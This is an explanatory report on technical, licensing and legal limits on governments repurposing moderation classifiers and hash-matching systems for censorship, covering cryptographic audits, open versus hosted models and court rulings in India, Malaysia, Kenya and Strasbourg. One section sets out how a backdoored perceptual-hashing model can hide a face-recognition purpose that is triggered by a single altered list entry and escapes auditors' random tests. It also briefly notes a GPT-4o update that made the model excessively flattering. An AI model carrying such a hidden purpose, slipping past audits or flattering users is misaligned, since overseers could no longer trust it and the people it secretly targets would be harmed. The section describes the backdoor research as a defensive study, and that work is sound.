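A published fingerprint doesn't tell the reporter whether the photo of the oxygen cylinders is on the list. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three cryptographic methods that would help. One lets outside groups certify that they approve the list. Another lets the operator prove that a particular lawful image is not on it. With a third, users eventually find out if the system has wrongly matched one of their photos.

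A newspaper could use the second method to ask for proof about its own pictures before an election. Scheffler and colleagues describe their methods as practical and efficient but concede that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software. Someone also has to know which image to ask about, and the operator has to agree to answer.

### An image matcher with a hidden second purpose

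Checking the list isn't enough if the matching software has been altered. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained image-matching models to find copies of known images and secretly recognise one person's face. They made ten such models, each with a different target, and compared them with ten ordinary ones. The table gives the median results.

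| | Ordinary model | Model with a hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for copies of known images | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Precision for copies of known images | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photos of the target person that the model flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Wrong matches per million photos in a simulated system | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The hidden purpose had almost no effect on performance at the official one. The models also didn't recognise other people's faces, so an auditor who tested them with random portraits would find nothing unusual.

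The attacker has to add only one image to the list to activate the face recognition. Jain and colleagues changed an unrelated picture so that its hash matched the target's face but it still looked almost the same. They used dog photos in place of illegal images. In a real system, an auditor who inspected the new entry would see an illegal picture that seemed to belong on the list.

Apple's other safeguards would have made this harder. Two organisations would have had to supply the same altered hash, and a reviewer would have seen ordinary photos of the target and reported nothing. Jain and colleagues assume that the flagged photos reach the attacker, for instance because a law requires companies to send them to the police. Both kinds of model in their simulation made far more wrong matches than Apple measured for its own system, so the attack might work less well with stricter settings. A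 public fingerprint of the software would not have exposed the attack, because every phone would have received the same altered model.

An auditor can discover the hidden purpose by guessing the target and testing the model on new photos of that person. At the median rate, a model would flag about 13 of 20 such photos, but probably no photos of anyone else. Auditors could run this test for party leaders and well-known journalists, but would be unlikely to think of testing for an unknown activist.

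Jain and colleagues tested only images. Text models can also contain hidden behaviour, and Casper and colleagues warn that the risk grows when many people modify and redistribute a model before someone uses it.

### Proving which model made a decision

A platform could also publish a fingerprint of its classifier and later prove that this exact model scored a post. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let it do this without revealing the model.

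The main obstacle to such proofs has been the computing time they take. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof took 15 minutes, a platform that classified a million posts a day would need about 10,000 processors working around the clock. Newer systems may be much faster. A platform would also need to prove only the decisions that users dispute, and 15 minutes is a reasonable amount of time to spend checking why the reporter's post disappeared.

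The fingerprint has to cover the written policy and the threshold as well as the model, or the operator could rewrite the policy and still truthfully prove that the model was unchanged. If it covers all three, the reporter could discover if the platform secretly used a lower threshold for posts about the health ministry. The proof would not show that the policy was fair, that the model had no hidden purpose, or that nobody had sent the flagged post to the police.

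This would burden honest platforms too. Spammers could exploit a published policy and threshold, and a platform that updated its rules every day during an epidemic would have to explain each new fingerprint. A ministry that runs its own classifier in secret has no reason to publish a fingerprint unless a law or court requires it to.

### Licences that forbid censorship

Zentropi released CoPE, its policy-conditioned classifier, under an OpenRAIL licence, which lets people download and adapt the model but forbids certain uses. Chakrabarti and colleagues recognise that CoPE could make state censorship more effective.

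Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that developers of such models explicitly prohibit mass surveillance and require users to protect privacy, with definitions taken from the guidance of a UN Special Rapporteur. Users would have to pass these restrictions on to anyone they gave the model to. A developer that found a violation could restrict or update the model. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that such terms are hard to enforce, but they think explicit restrictions can improve accountability "in places where rule of law is respected".

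That excludes many of the governments most likely to jail a reporter. The developer would first have to learn that a ministry was using the model on its own computers, then sue the ministry in the country's own courts or persuade a foreign court that state immunity did not protect it. An update would not reach a copy that the ministry kept offline. Casper and colleagues describe ways to identify a model by hidden marks or by patterns in its parameters. These could help prove a violation, but an investigator would still need some access to the ministry's system.

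Courts can enforce the terms of a free licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence may infringe copyright. The dispute was about attribution in model-railway software, so it didn't test a ban on a particular use. When someone does breach such a ban, the developer may be able to do little about it. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool with Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but couldn't take back the downloaded model.

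It is also hard to word a licence that forbids censorship but permits moderation. A ban on mass surveillance might not cover a ministry that orders the removal of critical posts without recording who wrote them. A ban on suppressing lawful speech would cover the ministry, but also a gardening forum that removes posts about politics.

OpenAI chose far more permissive terms for its own policy-conditioned classifiers. It released them under the Apache 2.0 licence with a usage policy, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict what people use the software for, so any limits on purpose have to come from the usage policy. Even a rule that users must obey the law would do little to stop a ministry from using the classifiers for censorship where a fake-news law authorises it to search for false reports.

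Permissive terms are valuable to small communities. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* welcomes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". A forum that relies on the model doesn't have to worry that OpenAI will raise the price or give in to a politician who dislikes the forum. An OpenRAIL licence offers less certainty, because a company's lawyers must consider whether the developer might later restrict the model or object to how the company uses it. But a ministry can also rely on gpt-oss-safeguard remaining available.

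A restrictive licence probably has the most effect on government contractors. A contractor in a country with independent courts could lose money and customers if it broke the terms, so its lawyers might refuse a request to search for critics, or its engineers might cite the licence as a reason to object.

### Hosted models and downloaded models

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can stop a customer without going to court. It can check who its customers are, examine how they use the model and close their accounts, as OpenAI did with users who asked for help with monitoring tools. It can also withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after finding that an update had made the model excessively flattering. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times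 a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

The host of a policy-conditioned classifier can see the customer's policy, which is the most useful evidence of a new target. Suppose a customer has used a model for months to find posts promoting false cures, then changes the policy to cover any claim that the health ministry denies. The host could detect the edit automatically and ask the customer about it before processing more posts. A careful customer might avoid this by writing a vaguer policy or working through a contractor with a harmless name.

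The host sees much less of what the customer does with the result. It may know that the customer flagged the oxygen post, but not whether the customer deleted it, attached a correction or gave the reporter's name to the police. The host's own government may also be the customer, or may be able to order the host to cooperate.

Monitoring is a serious privacy problem for legitimate users because the host has to be able to see what they send. A forum for people who have escaped violent partners may not want another company to read its members' posts, or to hold records that someone could steal or a court could demand. The forum can avoid this by downloading CoPE and running it on its own computer, but the ministry can do the same, and the developer then can't see the posts that either one classifies.

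Some developers have tried to combine the two approaches by checking applicants before letting them download a model. Meta did this with the first version of Llama in 2023, but someone soon leaked it, and anyone could then download it without Meta's approval. A developer can also host a model for a trial period, watch for misuse and then decide whether to publish it. The trial may reveal a danger before release, but the developer still gives up control if it publishes the model.

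Encryption might eventually let customers hold a model they can't use without the developer's help. Casper and colleagues report that current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than even CoPE has.

Access controls on one model also achieve little if the censor can download another that is good enough, as Henderson and colleagues point out. CoPE and gpt-oss-safeguard are already public. If a developer keeps its next classifier on its own servers, a censor misses out only on what that classifier does better than the public ones. The improvement may be small for familiar harms in English. It is probably larger for irony, coded references and languages that small models handle badly, so keeping the classifier on the developer's servers may do more to protect critics who write in those ways than critics who complain plainly.

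### The constraints compared

The table covers an operator who wants to give a classifier a new target.

| Constraint | Whom it binds | What it can detect or prevent | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to retraining | Anyone who needs to fine-tune the model | Slows fine-tuning for a target the developer foresaw | Outside teams have undone it within several hundred steps; a new written policy needs no retraining |
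| Public fingerprint and joint approval of a list | An operator that accepts audits, and the bodies that supply entries | Reveals secret changes and blocks entries from one body alone | Several bodies can approve a bad entry; the matching model may have a hidden purpose |
| Proof of which model ran | An operator that has published fingerprints of its model, policy and threshold | Reveals a secret substitution in a disputed decision | Doesn't show that the policy is fair or who receives the flagged posts |
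| Licence with use restrictions | Companies and contractors that a court can reach | Gives the developer grounds to sue and staff a reason to refuse | The developer may never learn of a violation; states can ignore the terms |
| Hosted access | The host's customers | Reveals suspicious policies and lets the host close accounts | Fails once the weights are public or another open model is good enough |

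## Which courts, laws and oversight bodies have limited such use?

A ministry can ignore a developer's licence more easily than a constitutional court or a parliament that its opponents control. Courts in India and Kenya have struck down government powers over false information, and Malaysia's parliament repealed a fake-news law after an election. These decisions settled who may declare a statement false and what can happen to people who repeat it. None concerned a classifier, but they affect any system that relies on such declarations to find posts.

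### India's Fact Check Unit

In April 2023 India's government amended its IT rules to provide for an official unit that would check claims about the government. Platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that the unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading". If they didn't, they risked losing their legal protection from liability for users' posts. If the hospital without oxygen had belonged to the central government, the unit could have declared the reporter's post false, and platforms that used claim matching could then have removed every copy.

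The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and a magazine association challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, where the two judges disagreed in January 2024. Justice G.S. Patel found it unconstitutional because it let the government determine the truth about its own affairs. "Anything could be said to be 'fake'," he wrote, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*. Justice Neela Gokhale considered the challenge premature because it rested on fears of misuse.

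Gokhale had a point, since the government had not yet appointed the unit and nobody could show it had mislabelled anything. But evidence of misuse might have been slow to appear, because a platform that wanted to keep its legal protection would probably have removed labelled posts without going to court. In March 2024 the government gave the role to the existing fact-checkers at its Press Information Bureau. The Supreme Court suspended the appointment a day later, so the unit never used the new power.

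In September 2024 a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, agreed with Patel, and the court formally struck down the rule, as Rediff's *'Unconstitutional': HC formally strikes down govt's fact checking unit* (2024) reported. According to Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment*, he found that the rule did not define "fake", "false" or "misleading", and that this vagueness would push platforms to remove lawful posts. The rule also applied to a report online but not to the same report in print. The government proposed saving the rule by reading it to cover only fake or false information, but Chandurkar replied that this would mean deleting "misleading" from the text.

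He also held that the unit was an "arbiter in its own cause", and that being able to challenge its decisions in court afterwards was not an adequate safeguard. The conflict of interest is the reason that matters most outside India, because it remains even if a government replaces a vague definition with a precise one. Singapore's ministers have the same conflict when they order corrections of claims about their own policies.

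The government appealed, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the Bombay ruling during the appeal. It sent the case to three judges, who have yet to decide it. Chief Justice Surya Kant said that false content online could be dangerous but that any regulation would need clearly defined safeguards. When the challengers asked who would decide what was fake, the government answered, "when we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire.

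The Press Information Bureau still publishes fact-checks, but the Bombay court removed the consequence for platforms that disagree with them. Fact-checks can still have consequences in other ways. For example, an order of the Delhi High Court (2026) summarises a petition against posts that attacked senior judges, and the petitioner cited a clarification the fact-checkers had issued on 10 June.

Officials can still demand removals through the Sahyog portal, which Kamra has challenged separately. In September 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a petition to have "anti-government" content taken down (Jain, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects PIL To Remove "Anti-Government" & "Anti-Judiciary" Social Media Content*). But the judges told the petitioner to take the complaint to the authorities (Free Press Journal, *SC Rejects PIL Seeking Removal Of Social Media Content Over Communal Disharmony*), which leaves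 the decision with the officials whom the posts criticise.

### Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act

Malaysia's parliament passed its Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, weeks before a general election. The maximum penalty was six years in prison and a fine of 500,000 ringgit (about $119,000). Rights groups accused Prime Minister Najib Razak of using the law to cover up corruption allegations, according to *Malaysia parliament scraps law penalising fake news* (Latiff, 2019).

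A week before the vote, police said they were investigating the opposition's leader, Mahathir Mohamad, who had claimed that someone had sabotaged his plane. Three days later they were also investigating Rafizi Ramli, another opposition leader, who had said that officials stopped a candidate from filing nomination papers. DW's *Malaysian opposition snared in 'fake news' law* (2018) reports that the first person convicted was a Danish citizen, who pleaded guilty to inaccurately criticising the police in a video. He received a week in prison and a fine.

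After Mahathir won the election, the lower house voted to repeal the Act in August 2018, but Najib's coalition still controlled the Senate, which rejected the bill. The lower house passed it again in October 2019, and the repeal succeeded because the Senate can't block a bill twice, according to BenarNews' *Malaysian MPs Discard Law against Fake News*.

During the 2018 debate the former law minister Azalina Othman Said, who had introduced the law, insisted it had not led to political persecution. Mohd Hanipa, a member of the new government, answered that "there was a political investigation", Pacific Media Watch reported. Azalina's claim is partly right because prosecutors never charged Mahathir, but a police investigation in the last week of a campaign can damage a candidate even without a charge.

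No court ended Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act. Mahathir Mohamad, who had promised to repeal it, was able to stand for election while under investigation. If the law had disqualified candidates under investigation, Najib Razak might have remained prime minister and the Act might have remained in force.

Malaysia's repeal of the 2018 Act lasted 17 months. In January 2021 the country declared a state of emergency over COVID-19 and suspended parliament, and in March the government issued an ordinance that repeated key parts of the Act almost word for word. It punished false news about the pandemic or the emergency with up to three years in prison. The communications minister promised to act against "fake news, not criticism", according to Global Voices. ARTICLE 19's *Malaysia* (2021) reports that by June police had opened at least 21 investigations and prosecutors had charged at least two people.

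Malaysian emergency ordinances lapse six months after the emergency ends. This one would have lasted until February 2022, according to Malay Mail (2021), but the lower house annulled it in October 2021 and the Senate agreed in December (Free Malaysia Today's *Dewan Negara approves revocation of emergency ordinances* (2021)). The courts again did little to limit the law. One dismissed the Malaysian Bar's constitutional challenge in 2024, long after the annulment, as JURIST's *Malaysia court dismisses bar council constitutional challenge to ‘fake news’ emergency proclamation* (2024) reported.

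Malaysia also has an older and more durable offence in section 233 of its Communications and Multimedia Act, which punishes "false" and certain other online communications if the sender intends to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass someone. In 2021 prosecutors used the section against Heidy Quah, an activist who had described poor conditions in immigration detention centres, but they charged her over offensive content rather than false content.

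In February 2026 Malaysia's highest court, the Federal Court, upheld the section but read it narrowly. The sender's dominant purpose must be to cause real distress or harm, and prosecutors can't infer that purpose from the content alone. Political discourse, satire and public-interest posts are therefore outside the offence. Kumar and Ng (2026), in *S.233(1)(a) of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998*, report that the court told the attorney general to publish guidelines for prosecutors. More than five years after Quah wrote her post, the court also said that she should never have been prosecuted. Under the court's reading of the section, the evidence that Turkish prosecutors brought against Fatih Ergin would not have been enough.

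### Rulings against false-news offences in Kenya and Strasbourg

In March 2026 Kenya's Court of Appeal struck down two offences of publishing false information. According to ARTICLE 19's *Kenya*, one carried up to two years in prison, and the other, which covered false information that caused panic or violence, carried up to ten. The judges compared the offences to "unguided missiles" that were likely to hit innocent citizens.

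The ruling came eight years after the law passed. Kenya's High Court had already struck down an earlier offence covering false messages in 2016, and parliament wrote new ones two years later. As in Jordan, officials who lose one speech offence can often use another. The appeal judges left in place a vaguely worded offence of cyber harassment, which carries up to ten years in prison and which police have used to arrest journalists. CPJ's *Kenya court strikes down ‘fake news’ sections of cyber law* (2026) mentions a reporter whom prosecutors charged with it over a mistaken WhatsApp message.

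Kenya's false-news offences could still return. The director of public prosecutions has appealed the ruling against them, and in July the Supreme Court gave the speaker of parliament extra time to appeal as well (*The Speaker, National Assembly v The Bloggers Association of Kenya*, 2026). Both argue that the ruling leaves a gap in the law.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a case involving a narrowly worded law. In May 2020 Mariya Avagyan, who ran a nail salon in the Russian city of Krasnodar, wrote in an Instagram comment that the region had no cases of coronavirus and asked why the government would need people to think otherwise. One person liked the comment and another contradicted it. Five days later the police printed out her comment and charged her.

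Russian law required proof that the information was socially important, that the defendant knew it was untrue, that she presented it as a reliable report, and that it created a specific danger. The judge fined her 30,000 roubles (about €390) because she had offered no evidence that the virus was absent. No prosecutor took part in the trial, so nobody was responsible for proving the offence.

The European Court of Human Rights found in *Case of Avagyan v. Russia* (2025) that Russia had turned an offence of deliberate lying into "strict liability for unproven statements". The judges accepted that a state may fight false information in an epidemic, but not by punishing people for doubting official figures. Avagyan's claim was almost certainly wrong, so the ruling is more useful to reporters than one about a true statement would be, because it protects people who make mistakes when debating what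 the authorities are hiding.

The same court had ruled two months earlier in favour of 178 people and two media organisations whom Russia had restricted over the war in Ukraine. It found a "coordinated effort to suppress dissent", according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia for silencing criticism*. In July 2025 it also ruled that Russia had violated Google's free-speech rights by penalising it for hosting some content and refusing to host other content (McGonagle 2025, *Violation of Big Tech’s free speech rights by Russia*). Doughty Street Chambers' *Russia’s measures to restrict access to social media platforms violate Article 10* reports that X and Meta won a similar case in January 2026.

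Platforms' own rights could help limit this censorship in other countries, because a platform knows which orders it received. The users in *Murthy v. Missouri* lost because they couldn't connect particular officials to particular removals. But a platform has to be willing to sue, and Russia, which left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, does not carry out the European Court of Human Rights' judgments.

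### Appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users several ways to challenge a platform without proving that a government was involved. If a platform hides the oxygen post, it must tell the reporter which rule the post broke and whether it used automated tools. The reporter then has six months to appeal to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't let software alone decide the appeal. If the appeal fails, the reporter can go to an independent dispute body or to court.

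| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Number of cases | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform itself | From the Act's start to early 2026 | 165 million appeals | 30% |
| Dispute bodies, for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies | October 2025 to September 2026 | 43,000 received | About three-quarters of cases in which it saw the content |

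The first two rows come from the European Commission and the third from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Platforms reversed about 50 million of their own decisions, far more than any court could correct. These reversals don't mean that 30% of all removals were wrong, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Some disputes come from users who want a platform to remove something, such as a scam, so a reversal doesn't always restore speech. None of the figures separates political posts from the rest.

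According to the Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, not national or EU law. A right to appeal limited to government orders would have excluded nearly all of these decisions, including any removals a platform made under its own rules to please a government.

The outside bodies are less powerful than their reversal rates suggest, because platforms don't have to follow their decisions. They also depend on platforms to send them the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe wrote in Tech Policy Press that by the end of March 2026 it had been able to review content in fewer than 150 disputes over suspended accounts. In most such cases, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide the content. This is a serious problem for journalists, who can lose years of work when a platform suspends their account.

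Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, likewise found that platforms' participation was uneven, though Eder and Russo work for a dispute body and would benefit from stronger duties on platforms. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, criticise how the bodies are funded. All eleven are free for users and charge the platform whichever side wins, so a body earns more by handling more cases. The concern is reasonable, but Sullivan and colleagues call for a study of the effects and don't claim to have shown that the decisions are bad. Decisions can also come too late to help in a case like the hospital's oxygen shortage, because a dispute body normally has 90 days to decide.

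### Trusted flaggers, researchers and political pressure

The Act also lets national regulators name expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", whose notices about illegal content platforms must handle first. The platform still decides whether to remove the post. Flaggers must publish yearly reports, and they can lose their status if they send too many poor notices. They must be independent of the platforms, but the Act doesn't require them to be independent of the government, and a police unit can qualify.

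National law largely determines what counts as illegal. Greece, for example, makes spreading false news an offence, so a trusted flagger there could report a post on that ground, and the Act's procedures would then help to enforce a fake-news law. If the post is removed, the user should at least learn that the removal followed a notice. But an informal request under the platform's own rules, like those from Israel's state attorney's office, might leave no such record.

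Researchers can help expose such requests. The largest platforms and search engines must give them access to public data and, since October 2025, must also give approved researchers some internal data for studying risks to society. The list of covered services grew in August 2026 to include ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, for the design of its paid verification badges and for its poor records of advertisements. The fine did not penalise X for leaving any post up, though some American politicians called it censorship.

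A better example for critics is the public letter that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, sent to X's owner, Elon Musk, in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on the platform. Breton reminded Musk of X's duties to limit harmful content, mentioned the Commission's open proceedings against X, and said the Commission would use all its powers if necessary. The Commission later said it had not approved the letter, and X broadcast the interview. But a regulator who mentions penalties shortly before a presidential candidate speaks is applying the kind of pressure that US courts examine as possible coercion. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue, so a company might reasonably take such a letter seriously even if the Commission had not approved it.

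### Records of takedown requests

Lumen, a database founded by researchers at Harvard University, publishes copies of removal requests that companies choose to share. In April 2021, while Indian hospitals were running out of oxygen, Twitter's entries showed that the Indian government had ordered it to hide tweets criticising the handling of the pandemic, including some by an opposition member of parliament. The government said it was acting against misleading posts that could cause panic, but because the order was public, journalists could read the tweets and judge for themselves.

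Two years later the news site Rest of World used Lumen's records to show that the share of government demands Twitter fully carried out had risen from about half to more than 80% after Musk bought the company. That same month, Twitter stopped sending Lumen the requests it received, which it was free to do because sharing them had always been voluntary.

Secrecy rules can have the same effect. India's blocking rules require "strict confidentiality" about requests under Section 69A and the action taken on them. Companies can still publish totals, as Meta does for India, but these don't show whether the posts were scams or news reports.

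Notifying the person who wrote a post can reveal more than publishing a total. Singh reported that X had sent Sachin Gupta copies of the police notices against him, so he could ask senior officers whether they had approved them. But such a notice reaches only one person, who may be too frightened to publish it, so the two kinds of disclosure work best together.

### Design choices compared

| Choice | Where it helped | How officials can get around it |
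|---|---|---|
| A court decides before removal | Kenya's High Court struck down a committee's power to block websites without a judge | Judges can approve hundreds of accounts with template reasons, as in Turkey |
| Notice to the speaker | Gupta could question the officers' authority | Confidentiality rules, or notice that arrives too late |
| Narrow definition with proof of intent | Malaysia's Federal Court protected political and public-interest speech | Courts can skip the proof, as in Avagyan's case |
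| Expiry date | Malaysia's emergency ordinance could not outlast the emergency by more than six months | Police can open many cases before it expires, and the government can issue a new law |
| Separate bodies for labelling and punishing | Indian officials can publish fact-checks that don't bind platforms | Other officials can use the label as evidence |

In July 2026, a Kenyan court struck down provisions that let a committee block online content, according to ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026). The committee's targets included terrorism and child sexual exploitation, for which many people would accept quick action. The court objected that officials could decide by themselves what was unlawful and order its removal.

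Going to court first takes time, which matters when someone is circulating a forged notice with the wrong polling date. To keep court review but make it faster, a 2018 French law requires a judge to decide within 48 hours whether to stop a false claim, but only in the three months before a national election. The claim must be plainly false, and someone must be spreading it deliberately, on a large scale and by artificial means such as paid or automated accounts.

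In the first case, in 2019, two Communist politicians asked a Paris court to make Twitter remove a post by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, who had said that demonstrators attacked a hospital. The judges refused because the post, though exaggerated, had some basis in fact, and they saw no sign that it had been spread artificially. A law this narrow does little against ordinary falsehoods, but it would also be hard to use against the reporter with the oxygen story.

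Separating labels from punishment is especially important for classifiers, because it stops an error rate chosen for one purpose from being applied to another. An agency could use a classifier to find rumours that need a public answer, while the police would need their own evidence of a crime. Russia's regulator did the opposite when it connected its monitoring centre to the security services. The separation works only if the detecting agency can't pass on authors' names, and a rule against sharing names is easier to audit than a promise to use them responsibly.

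### What works without independent judges

One objection to all of these safeguards is that they need an independent judiciary, which the governments most likely to jail a reporter don't allow. This is largely true of individual remedies. Avagyan won in Strasbourg five years after she was fined, against a state that no longer recognised the court. Turkey is still bound by the Convention, but it kept the philanthropist Osman Kavala in prison for years after the same court called for his release in 2019, so a Turkish reporter could win on the reasoning in Avagyan's case and still stay in jail.

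Malaysia's repeal depended on voters and a parliamentary rule, not on judges. It required an election that the government could lose, which Russia doesn't have. Disclosure can work without courts or such elections. Hackers exposed the plans of Russia's regulator, and a platform based abroad can publish the orders it receives if it is willing to risk fines or a ban. Publication alone doesn't free anyone, but it gives foreign platforms, contractors and software developers a reason to refuse the next request.

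A country's courts are also rarely all obedient to the government or all independent of it. Turkish courts jailed İsmail Arı in October 2026 and acquitted him a month later. In such a system, a simple prohibition may protect people better than a balancing test. A judge who wants to please the government can easily find that a post threatened public peace, but would have more trouble justifying an arrest if the statute banned all pretrial detention for speech offences. The government could repeal that ban, but it would have to do so publicly.
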